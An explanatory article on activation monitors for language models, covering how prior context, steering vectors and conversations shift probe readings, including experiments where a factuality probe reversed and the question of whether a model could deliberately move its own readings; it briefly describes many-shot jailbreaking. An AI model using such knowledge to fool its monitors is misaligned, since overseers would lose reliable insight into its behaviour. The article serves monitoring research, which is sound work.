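# Can a model's own earlier output change what activation monitors read later?

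## How earlier text reaches an activation monitor

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and checks the model's internal numbers for signs of something its operators want to catch, such as lying or harmful intent. Its main advantage is that it costs little to run, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Having a second, equally capable language model check every conversation could double the cost of a service. Google already runs activation monitors on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the ones that flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

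Those monitors score what users send in, and Kramár and colleagues leave the model's own output to future work. During a long task, a model fills its context (all the text it can see) with its own replies, the results of its tool calls, and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. The internal numbers for each new word depend on all of that text, so what the model wrote earlier could change how a monitor scores what the model writes now, by accident or possibly on purpose.

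### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at each token as a running sum called the residual stream. The sum starts with an embedding that depends only on which token it is, and every layer adds to the sum. The monitor reads activations, each of which is the vector for one token at one layer.

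Most of the work inside a layer happens to each token separately. Attention is the exception. For every token the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares i's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the value vectors under those weights:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_t≤i exp(q_i · k_t / √d)

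o_i = Σ_j≤i a_ij v_j

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the dimension of these vectors, a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and o_i is the result, which is added to token i's running sum after one more multiplication. Attention moves information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Since later tokens can't alter earlier ones, a server can compute each token's keys and values once and store them in what engineers call the KV cache. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, note that a token's entries depend on all the tokens before it, so the same word has different entries at different places in a conversation. The activations a monitor reads depend on earlier tokens in the same way.

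### From an activation to a score

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. A researcher collects texts that show some condition and texts that don't, runs the model on both, saves the activations from a middle layer, and fits a logistic regression to tell them apart. The fit yields a vector w, which is a direction in the space of activations, and a number b. For a new activation h,

score = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

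The product w · h measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and the sigmoid maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A sentence has many tokens, so a monitor also needs a rule for pooling their scores into one score, which is its reading of the sentence.

The operator needs a threshold to act on a reading. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above it, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that score below it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on a validation set, where a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack because nearly all traffic is harmless. The threshold then stays fixed, so if something in a longer conversation pushes the scores up or down, the error rates change too.

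Researchers often report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports weak results for ten probes meant to predict whether a model would write a particular marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks when it read the token just before the reasoning began, so it ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order. Later in the reasoning, scores fell close to 0.5 on two of the benchmarks, although a few probes reached about 0.70 or better on another.

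AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked. If a long context raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC within that context would stay the same, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold might rise sharply.

### The same tokens give the same activations

With the weights fixed, the activation for token t at a given layer depends only on tokens 1 to t. The server usually samples each next token at random from the model's probabilities, but only the sampled token enters the next step. The KV cache doesn't add a hidden memory, since anyone with the weights and the tokens can rebuild it.

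Earlier output therefore affects later readings through its tokens. A fresh copy of the model given the same transcript produces the same activations as the first time. A person reading the transcript may still be unable to spot everything that affects a later reading, because the model may compute something at token 50 that it never puts into words, and later tokens can pick it up through the stored keys and values. The replay repeats that computation too.

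Experimenters distinguish on-policy text, which the model under study generated itself, from text taken from elsewhere and replayed into it. They also use prefills, which are pieces of text placed in the model's turn as though the model had written them. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the phase in which a server processes a prompt.) Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, prefilled "Yes" or "No" after a question and recorded the activation at that token. This gave them readings for both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen.

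*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Even a trivial change to the context therefore changes the later activation by some amount, so finding that an activation has moved is not informative by itself. The effect on a monitor depends on how much of the movement lies along w.

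The same text produces the same activations only up to rounding error. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation between identical requests to the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes trained to classify film reviews and spam messages from the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the probes read the prompt, which was identical in both runs, changing the batch size or the numerical precision flipped 0.076% of their classifications.

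Verdicts on generated text were less stable, because rounding sometimes leads a model to choose a different word, after which the two runs diverge. At the twentieth generated token, 0.15% of verdicts flipped where the runs' tokens had matched and 12.9% where they had diverged. This roughly 85-fold difference indicates that the flips came from changes in the text rather than directly from rounding. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, however, because in the diverged runs the token being probed could differ as well as the tokens before it. The tasks were also easy, and Khatri expects safety probes, which work on harder cases with narrower margins, to be more sensitive.

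### Edited activations and deleted reasoning

The rule that tokens determine activations holds only if nobody changes the activations directly, and researchers often do. A steering vector is a direction that they add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards some concept. A probe can use the same direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds one from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts and uses it both to read the model and to steer it. During steering, the visible text alone no longer determines what a monitor will read.

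Ordinary engineering can have a similar effect. *InferScale* (2026) describes a serving system that retrieves stored memories for a user and inserts their precomputed keys and values into the KV cache, so the model never processes the memories' text in place. Replaying the conversation as plain text may not exactly reproduce the activations from the original run.

A more common complication is that the earlier text may have been deleted. A chat template is the script that turns a list of messages into the sequence of tokens a model receives, and many templates leave out old reasoning. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains one such rule. Qwen-3's template finds the latest real user message, keeps the reasoning after it, and removes all reasoning before it. A chain of thought therefore stays in the input through a long run of tool calls and is removed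 when the user sends another message. This is consistent with the rule about tokens, because the deleted tokens are no longer part of the input.

Models differ in how much reasoning they keep from earlier turns, and several newer ones keep more. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models dropped the reasoning from previous turns, while Opus 4.5 and all models numbered 4.6 or higher keep it. Among open-weight models, Fireworks' *thinking history* lists Qwen 3.5 as always deleting old reasoning and Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 as keeping it by default. DeepSeek V4 keeps it only in conversations that declare tools. Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose some when a conversation switches models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so after a switch from Fable, Opus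 answers without it.

Deleted reasoning can still influence later activations through the answer it led to, which stays in the context. Deleting it can also mislead anyone comparing readings of the same reply. When a model first writes a reply, its reasoning comes just before it in the context. On the next turn, the server may process the reply without that reasoning, and the reply's activations will then differ even though its text is the same. An experimenter who replays a transcript therefore has to format it as the server did at the time.

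### One sentence, two scores

In a toy example, a model's activations have only two numbers, and a lie-detecting probe has weights w = (1.5, −1), bias b = −0.5 and a threshold of 0.7. The model, working as a computer administrator's assistant, writes "The backup finished." The last token contributes (1, 1) by itself. It gives half of its attention to one earlier word and the other half to words whose value vectors are zero. The earlier word's value vector is (0, 2) after context A and (2, 0) after context B, so attention adds (0, 1) in the first case and (1, 0) in the second.

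| | After context A | After context B |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own contribution | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Contribution from attention | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Activation h | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| w · h + b | 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1 | 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Score | 0.27 | 0.82 |

This change is called drift: the monitor's reading of the same text changes when only the context before it changes. Here, drift moves the sentence's reading over the threshold. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the monitor has made a mistake, because they are consistent with quite different explanations.

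In one example, a model says that a backup succeeded after reading a tool result. The result shows that the backup succeeded in context A and that it crashed in context B, so the same sentence is true in A and a lie in B. The model's state differs between the two contexts, and the monitor's reading correctly changes with it. A monitor whose readings never drifted with context would miss the lie, so the goal can't be to eliminate all drift.

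Or suppose that the backup succeeded in both cases, but in context B the model had earlier written a long summary of a fraud trial. The discussion of deceit leaves a trace along w that raises the score of the text that follows. The model's state with respect to lying is the same as before, so the high score is a misreading, a reading that is wrong about the condition the monitor is meant to detect.

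In the last possible explanation, every lie in the probe's training data was also a reply that the assistant wasn't supposed to give, and w picked up on this second property. In context B, the user has proposed a game in which every answer must be the reverse of the truth. The backup succeeded, so the rules required the model to say that it failed. The true answer breaks the rules and scores 0.82, while a false one would score low. The direction still tracks replies that the assistant isn't supposed to give, but in this game those replies are no longer lies.

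Telling these apart requires knowing independently whether the model lied, then comparing lies with honest statements within context B. If the fraud summary raises all scores by a similar amount, lies still score higher than honest statements, and raising the threshold fixes the monitor. In the reversal game, lies tend to score lower than honest statements, so the AUROC within that context drops below 0.5 and no threshold helps. Real contexts may well produce both effects to some degree.

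A monitor's reading is harder to check when the monitor is meant to detect something like what the model takes to be true, because there may be no independent fact to compare it with. Lampinen and colleagues faced this problem with conversations that reversed the readings of a factuality probe. They lean towards explaining the reversal as role-play, with the activations adapting to whatever role the conversation gives the model. Another possible interpretation is that the model had changed its view and the probe correctly detected the change. They also see this as a problem of construct validity, since a direction associated with factuality in some contexts may not have that meaning in others.

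### What the experiments can ask

Holding the final text fixed and varying what precedes it tests whether context changes a monitor's readings. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues makes some change almost certain, so the useful result is the size of the change, compared with the distance to the threshold and with the small rate at which rounding alone flips the monitor's decision.

Identical tokens give identical activations no matter who wrote them, so authorship can matter only through the tokens. It could do so in two ways. A model's own prose may differ from other people's in ways that affect its activations. The same words may also have a different effect in the model's turn than in the user's, because the markers that separate the turns are tokens too. Experiments on authorship therefore compare on-policy with replayed text, or move a passage from one speaker to the other.

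Whether a model can move its readings deliberately is the hardest question to test, because anyone can raise a sentiment probe's score by writing something cheerful, even without access to activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by making most of its targets obscure. Only six of its 42 scores come from ordinary concept probes, for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. Others use random directions with no obvious link to the meaning of a sentence. Each score covers the tokens of one sentence, with the rest of the conversation as context, so a model could influence a score in two ways. It could choose the words of the scored sentence, or it could write something beforehand that changes the score of a sentence whose words are already fixed.

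## Earlier answers in the context can act like a steering vector

A chat model normally answers no when asked whether it would make a remark typical of a psychopath. If its context holds dozens of exchanges in which it appears to agree with such remarks, it will probably answer yes. A researcher can produce the same change without those exchanges by adding a steering vector to the model's activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) fits a single equation to both effects. It treats each as a change in the model's belief in a concept, where "belief" means how strongly the model's answers favour that concept.

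If earlier answers have the same effect inside the model as a steering vector, they could also raise the score of a monitoring probe that reads a similar direction.

### A vector from two averages

The experiments use yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. For each persona, such as a psychopath, Bigelow and colleagues run the model on questions followed by the answer that fits the persona, and on questions followed by the other answer. They save the activation h at the last token each time and subtract one average from the other:

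d = (mean of h over persona answers) − (mean of h over other answers)

Anything the two sets share, such as the question format, cancels out. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so the difference between those two words should largely cancel too. To steer the model, the researchers replace h with h + m·d at one layer, where m is the strength. A negative m pushes the answers away from the persona.

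Steering would directly change the score of a linear probe at that layer. The score satisfies log(score / (1 − score)) = w · h + b, so steering adds m(w · d) to its log odds, whatever the context.

### Prior odds and evidence

Let c be the concept that the model answers as the persona would, and c′ the alternative that it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the probability of c after a context x:

p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / p(x)

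The same rule holds for c′. Dividing one equation by the other removes p(x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. The prior odds describe how strongly the model favours the persona before it has any examples. The likelihood ratio measures how much better c predicts the context than c′ does.

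Context enters the equation through the likelihood ratio. Every earlier answer in the main experiments fits the persona, so c predicts all N of them and c′ predicts none. If each example counted equally, the log likelihood ratio would grow in proportion to N. Earlier work found that later examples add less than the first ones, so the equation raises N to a power smaller than one.

Steering enters through the prior. It adds the same amount to the log odds for every context, and the prior is the part of the sum that doesn't depend on context. The full equation is

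log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o(c|x) is the posterior odds, b is now the log prior odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α set how fast the examples add up. The sigmoid of the total is the probability of the persona's answer.

Describing steering as a change in the prior is partly a convention. The answer depends only on the prior and the evidence combined, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether steering changed the prior or added a fixed amount of evidence.

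### Slow start, sudden change, plateau

Suppose b = −6, γ = 2, α = 0.5 and a = 2. The examples then contribute 2√N to the log odds, and each unit of steering contributes 2.

| Earlier examples N | Log odds, no steering | Probability | Log odds, m = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
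| 16 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 36 | 6 | 99.8% | 8 | over 99.9% |

Without steering, the first example adds 2 to the log odds but raises the probability by less than two percentage points. The tenth to sixteenth examples also add 2 in total, which raises the probability from 50% to 88%. The next twenty add twice as much, but can raise the probability by at most another 12 percentage points.

The two options become equally likely when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

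N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The crossover comes at 9 examples without steering, 4 with m = 1 and 16 with m = −1. Steering and context add up in log odds but not in probability, so the same amount of steering changes the probability little in an empty context and a lot near the crossover. If a monitor's score followed this curve, a test with three or four earlier exchanges would give little indication of the score after fifteen.

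### The persona experiments

The five main personas are a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 statements. Bigelow and colleagues placed between 0 and 128 question-and-answer exchanges before a new question and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer. They tried 25 context lengths, with 100 random sequences of exchanges at each, and combined them with 29 steering strengths. They used three open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

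For each model and persona, they averaged over the 100 sequences and fitted the equation's four parameters to the resulting 725 values. To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama (averaged over the five personas), 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. It was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took up the personas after only a few examples. For personas that the models already favoured, such as one interested in science, the correlation dropped to 0.87.

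This is good evidence that steering shifts the curve for context left or right predictably. It is weaker evidence about long contexts, because the fit included data from every context length at other steering strengths. The averaging also hides how much sets of exchanges differ, which matters because a monitor has to work on individual conversations.

A close fit also does not show that the model performs Bayesian inference. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted four formulas to the effect of added examples in small models trained on artificial data. A Bayesian formula, a logistic curve and two power laws fitted almost equally well, although the Bayesian one was best at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked how models update their stated probabilities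 as evidence arrives. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but come much closer to following it when they can reason and run code. The equation is probably best read as a description of average behaviour.

Additivity also has limits. At large steering strengths, the models' answers drifted towards chance, however many examples came before. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering can work differently at different points of a conversation, which a constant a·m doesn't allow for.

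In a side experiment that bears more directly on probes, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the psychopathy vector for Llama with earlier exchanges already in the context. A single added exchange turned the vector sharply away from its original direction. The new vectors also steered less well than the original when scaled to the same length. The direction that best separates the two kinds of answer therefore changes once the context contains earlier exchanges, so a probe trained on single questions could be using the wrong direction later in a conversation.

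### When the model wrote the answers itself

The researchers supplied all of those exchanges, including the persona's answers, which the models would rarely have given themselves because the prior odds were so low. The setup resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. Arora and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely at the outset but doesn't stop examples from bringing it back. In the worked example, lowering b from −6 to −8 would only move the crossover from 9 examples to 16.

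A model's own answers should work differently, at least in theory, because they bring in no outside information. Suppose a model's first answer is A with probability 30%, and its second is A with probability 65% if the first was A and 15% if it wasn't. The average probability of A on the second answer is still 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%. A Bayesian predictor's own answers can therefore make it more confident in one answer within a single run, but they don't change its average probability over many runs.

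Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested this on text the model had generated itself. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same commonsense question repeatedly, with all its previous answers in the context. The average probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, so the model's own output did systematically affect its answers early on. Starting the list with five answers sampled in separate conversations largely removed the shift. However, asking for repeated answers is unusual, and the effect may differ in ordinary tasks.

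A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals among their earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was also true of models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers.

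In longer exchanges it is hard to separate the effect of a model's own words from the effect of everyone else's. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate, but the context held the opponent's arguments as well as GPT-5's own. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models false answers to questions they had answered correctly. The models adopted the false answer more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy, and results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive. The number of earlier messages is therefore a poor guide to how far a context will move a model, because one tool result may outweigh many unsupported remarks.

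### Probe readings as a text unfolds

All of these experiments measured answers, and a change in answers doesn't guarantee a change in what a probe reads. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined activations in a case where the correct reading is known exactly. They used simple random processes that move between hidden states to generate strings from an alphabet of two or three letters. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every letter.

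The team gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. At the best layer, linear probes trained on the models' activations late in the string explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the ideal observer's probabilities. The same letter appears thousands of times in each string, and the correct reading each time depends on what came before it, so the probes are accurate because the activations drift with context. Readings were less accurate near the start of a string, where the models' predictions were also worse.

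In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked how Llama-3.1-8B's activations change over a short story. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 on concepts such as happiness, sadness and fear. Separately, they ran the model on the story alone, with no question, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activation at the end of each sentence. They trained the probes on 2,500 stories and tested them on 500.

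One test story follows a boy who falls down a hole, finds a group of frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls, sadness rises when he finds the creatures, and both reverse by the end. Across the test set, the probes' root-mean-square error at layer 9 was 0.09 for six emotions, 0.09 for six genres and 0.11 for six unrelated concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's activations therefore carried this information before anyone asked for it.

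The ratings and the activations also arranged the concepts similarly. When the researchers reduced each to a few dimensions, the distances between concepts in the two resulting maps correlated at 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the unrelated set. Steering towards one concept also changed the ratings for related ones. For example, steering towards sadness raised the model's ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, so a context that strongly expresses one emotion might affect a probe for another.

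Steering along a probe's direction at a single layer changed the readings there, but the effect faded within a few layers and the model's answers stayed the same. A reading can therefore change without a change in the behaviour it normally predicts. Changing the answers required steering along the probe's direction at several layers at once, whereas a difference-of-means vector changed them when applied at one layer.

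The model didn't write these stories, and each reading came from a different sentence, so the experiment doesn't isolate drift as it would if every reading came from the same final sentence. The probes also learned to predict the model's ratings of the stories, which could be wrong. The activations varied with the sentence number too. If that variation overlaps with the direction a monitor reads, its readings could change just because the text got longer.

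## Conversations that reverse a factuality probe

Unlike the story experiment, the tests by Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the text fixed and changed the context. They used a probe trained to separate true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model. They applied it to a single word, "Yes" or "No", after the same question in different conversations. After some conversations, the probe scored false answers above true ones, but only for questions about the subject of the conversation.

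### Two answers to every question

The training questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"). If most of the true answers had been "Yes", the probe could have scored well just by detecting that word. The researchers therefore balanced the set by having a language model rewrite each question so that the opposite answer became true. They also removed ambiguous questions by hand.

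The researchers trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict from Gemma's activation at the prefilled answer whether that answer was true. They tested it on the remaining 10%.

Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, expressed as log odds, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the true and false answers. The difference between the two scores is the question's contrast score. Adding up the contrast scores over a set of questions Q gives the margin:

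margin = Σ_q∈Q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall than false ones, and negative when they score lower. The example below uses made-up scores for two questions, one about sound in space and one about whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experience). The true answer to the first is "No", and the researchers also count "No" as the true answer to the second.

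| | Empty context | After a conversation about consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, "No" (true) | 3 | 2 |
| Sound, "Yes" (false) | −2 | −3 |
| Contrast score for sound | 5 | 5 |
| Qualia, "No" (true) | 2 | −2 |
| Qualia, "Yes" (false) | −1 | 1 |
| Contrast score for qualia | 3 | −3 |
| Margin | 8 | 2 |

Both scores for the sound question fall by one, so its contrast score stays at 5. The margin therefore does not reflect any shift that affects both answers equally. Because the margin over both questions stays positive while one of them reverses, it matters that the researchers computed separate margins for generic questions and for questions on the topic of the conversation.

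### Opposite day

Three exchanges were enough to reverse the first version of the probe. In the first exchange, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply already follows the rule by stating that today is not opposite day, so it won't give opposite answers. The other two exchanges contain example false answers, including the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

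The announcement alone greatly reduced the gap between true and false answers to the held-out questions, and the examples reversed it. Gemma's own answers changed too, from 99.0% correct on the general factual questions in an empty context to 11.8% on opposite day. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Results for both concepts were similar but noisier in another model, Qwen3 14B.

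This is a real case of the reversal game in the earlier backup example, since the regression could have picked up either truth or the kind of answer that a chat model's training encourages. To separate the two, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the training questions and refitted the probe. The labels still marked which answers were true, so the probe now had to score "No" above "Yes" for the sound question whether or not the game called for a false answer. The researchers then used this probe for their main experiments.

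### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers took the next two conversations from elsewhere and replayed them as though Gemma had taken part. One was a published conversation in which a user questions a chatbot about its consciousness. The other was a role-play, written by a Gemini model, in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The role-play was useful because the right answers about chakras are less open to dispute than those about machine consciousness.

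In both cases, the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same and the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The probe that had withstood opposite day therefore still failed on the subject under discussion. Gemma's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | Empty context | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
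| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The same probe still gave correct readings for questions such as the one about sound, so a general failure in long contexts can't explain these results. The researchers chose which layer to read partly by how well the probe handled generic facts in these same conversations, which favours stability on those facts. However, the sets of questions kept the same order at each of the other layers they checked, and the reversals appeared at about the depth where the probe first became reliable.

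A monitor in deployment reads only the answer that the model gives. After the chakras conversation, Gemma gave the false answer to every chakra question, and the false answers tended to score as more factual than the true ones. An operator who treated a high score as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the wrong answers. After the consciousness conversation, the scores of true and false answers also both shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side, which the margin between them does not show.

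The reversal also appeared in probes trained without labels of which answers are true. Contrast-consistent search finds such a probe by looking for a direction along which the two answers to a question get opposite scores. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified generic facts with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. After the conversations, many of these runs did worse than chance on the topical questions, and some did so even on generic facts. Model size seemed to matter. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion one showed little change, possibly because it makes less use of its context.

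The researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, to test whether it mattered that another model had written the original ones. They kept the user's messages as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed. The margin for consciousness questions reversed in much the same way, so another model's script worked about as well as Gemma's own replies. However, this comparison covers only one conversation, and the user's messages, which were nearly the same in both versions, may have caused much of the effect each time.

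### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two language models argue opposite sides of whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin for consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. An explanation based on the current speaker's role accounts for these swings more easily than the belief-updating equation of Bigelow and colleagues, in which evidence for one concept builds up over the context.

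The readings could also move back after a long run in one direction. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the scripted reply criticises them. This moved the margin for chakra questions a long way back towards the true answers but didn't make it positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic facts fell while Gemma's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%, so a probe's margin can evidently shrink without a matching loss of accuracy.

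Stories changed the probe's readings much less than the conversations did. The user asked for a science-fiction story, and the model's turn contained one. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed them somewhat more. Since the stories were also in the model's turn, placing unusual claims there isn't enough to reverse the probe. The assistant apparently has to make the claims as itself, but the stories also differed from the conversations in other ways, including what the user wrote.

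In a separate steering test at the token just before the answer, the researchers fitted a direction that predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes" and added it to the activations. In an empty context, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to all questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to chakra questions. The effect was more consistent across contexts on consciousness questions, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another. The direction came from a different token than the one used for the margins, so the experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction itself affects Gemma's answers.

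### Belief or role

The swings during the argument suggest that Gemma's readings followed the role it was playing rather than a lasting change in what it treated as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this question by having models play historical characters. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, played 15 characters, some real people and some general types from a period. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light.

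A detailed system prompt made Llama identify as the character in every test, but its truth readings hardly moved in comparison. For all 15 characters, falsehoods that the character believed scored slightly higher relative to other falsehoods, but they stayed close to those falsehoods and far from the range of true statements. Earlier question-and-answer pairs about the character's life had a similar but smaller effect.

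The researchers also trained versions of Llama to speak as each character, then told them that many experts disagreed with their claims. These models stood by only 14.2% of the falsehoods the character would have believed, but by 64.9% of the true statements the character would have accepted. The training had raised the readings of these falsehoods by just 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the typical reading of a false statement and 1 is that of a true one.

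Training can cause larger changes. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can behave badly in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a version of Llama trained this way, the readings for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When challenged, the model stood by 56% of the false claims it was tested on, and it often used them in later reasoning. This can reasonably be called a change in belief because it affected the readings, replies to challenges and reasoning, whereas the characters mostly changed what Llama said.

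These results make Gemma's reversals harder to explain, because a conversation alone was enough to cause them. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of a statement in the user's turn, while the Gemma experiments read an answer in the model's turn. That difference probably isn't the whole explanation, since the Llama results changed little when the researchers placed the statements in the model's turn. A more likely reason is that the assistant in the chakras conversation had already made claims about the subject of the test questions, while the prompts for the historical characters described who the character was and left the model to infer what the character believed.

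Role-play isn't needed for context to change how a model represents truth. The contrast score of a linear probe is w · v, where v = h⁺ − h⁻ is the difference between the activations for the true and false answers. Writing θ for the angle between w and v,

contrast score = |w| |v| cos θ

A longer v makes the score larger without changing its sign. The score turns negative only when θ exceeds 90 degrees. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how such difference vectors change when a document comes before a statement. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on material including fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills.

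Added context generally made the vectors longer and always rotated them. The vectors with and without context were almost at right angles in the early layers but much more alike in the middle layers, where probes tend to work best. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training caused more rotation than documents that agreed with it. These angles are between pairs of vectors, not between a vector and a probe's weights, so they don't directly measure probe errors. Still, a direction learned without context may fit poorly once an ordinary document is present, and the fit may be worst when the document gives the model reason to change its answer.

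### When a reversed probe still contains the truth

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) argues that when a probe ranks answers in the wrong order, this doesn't necessarily mean the model has hidden or lost track of the truth. The paper tests this with a simple game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a letter.

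| Trial | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials. The secret bit and the required answer are identical on all of them, so labelling the data by either one produces the same probe. Nothing in the training data determines whether the probe detects the truth or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing".

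The secret bit and the required answer are opposite labels on rival trials, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to one. A probe that scores 0.1 as a truth detector therefore scores 0.9 as a detector of the required answer, and its low score doesn't show that the truth has disappeared from the activations.

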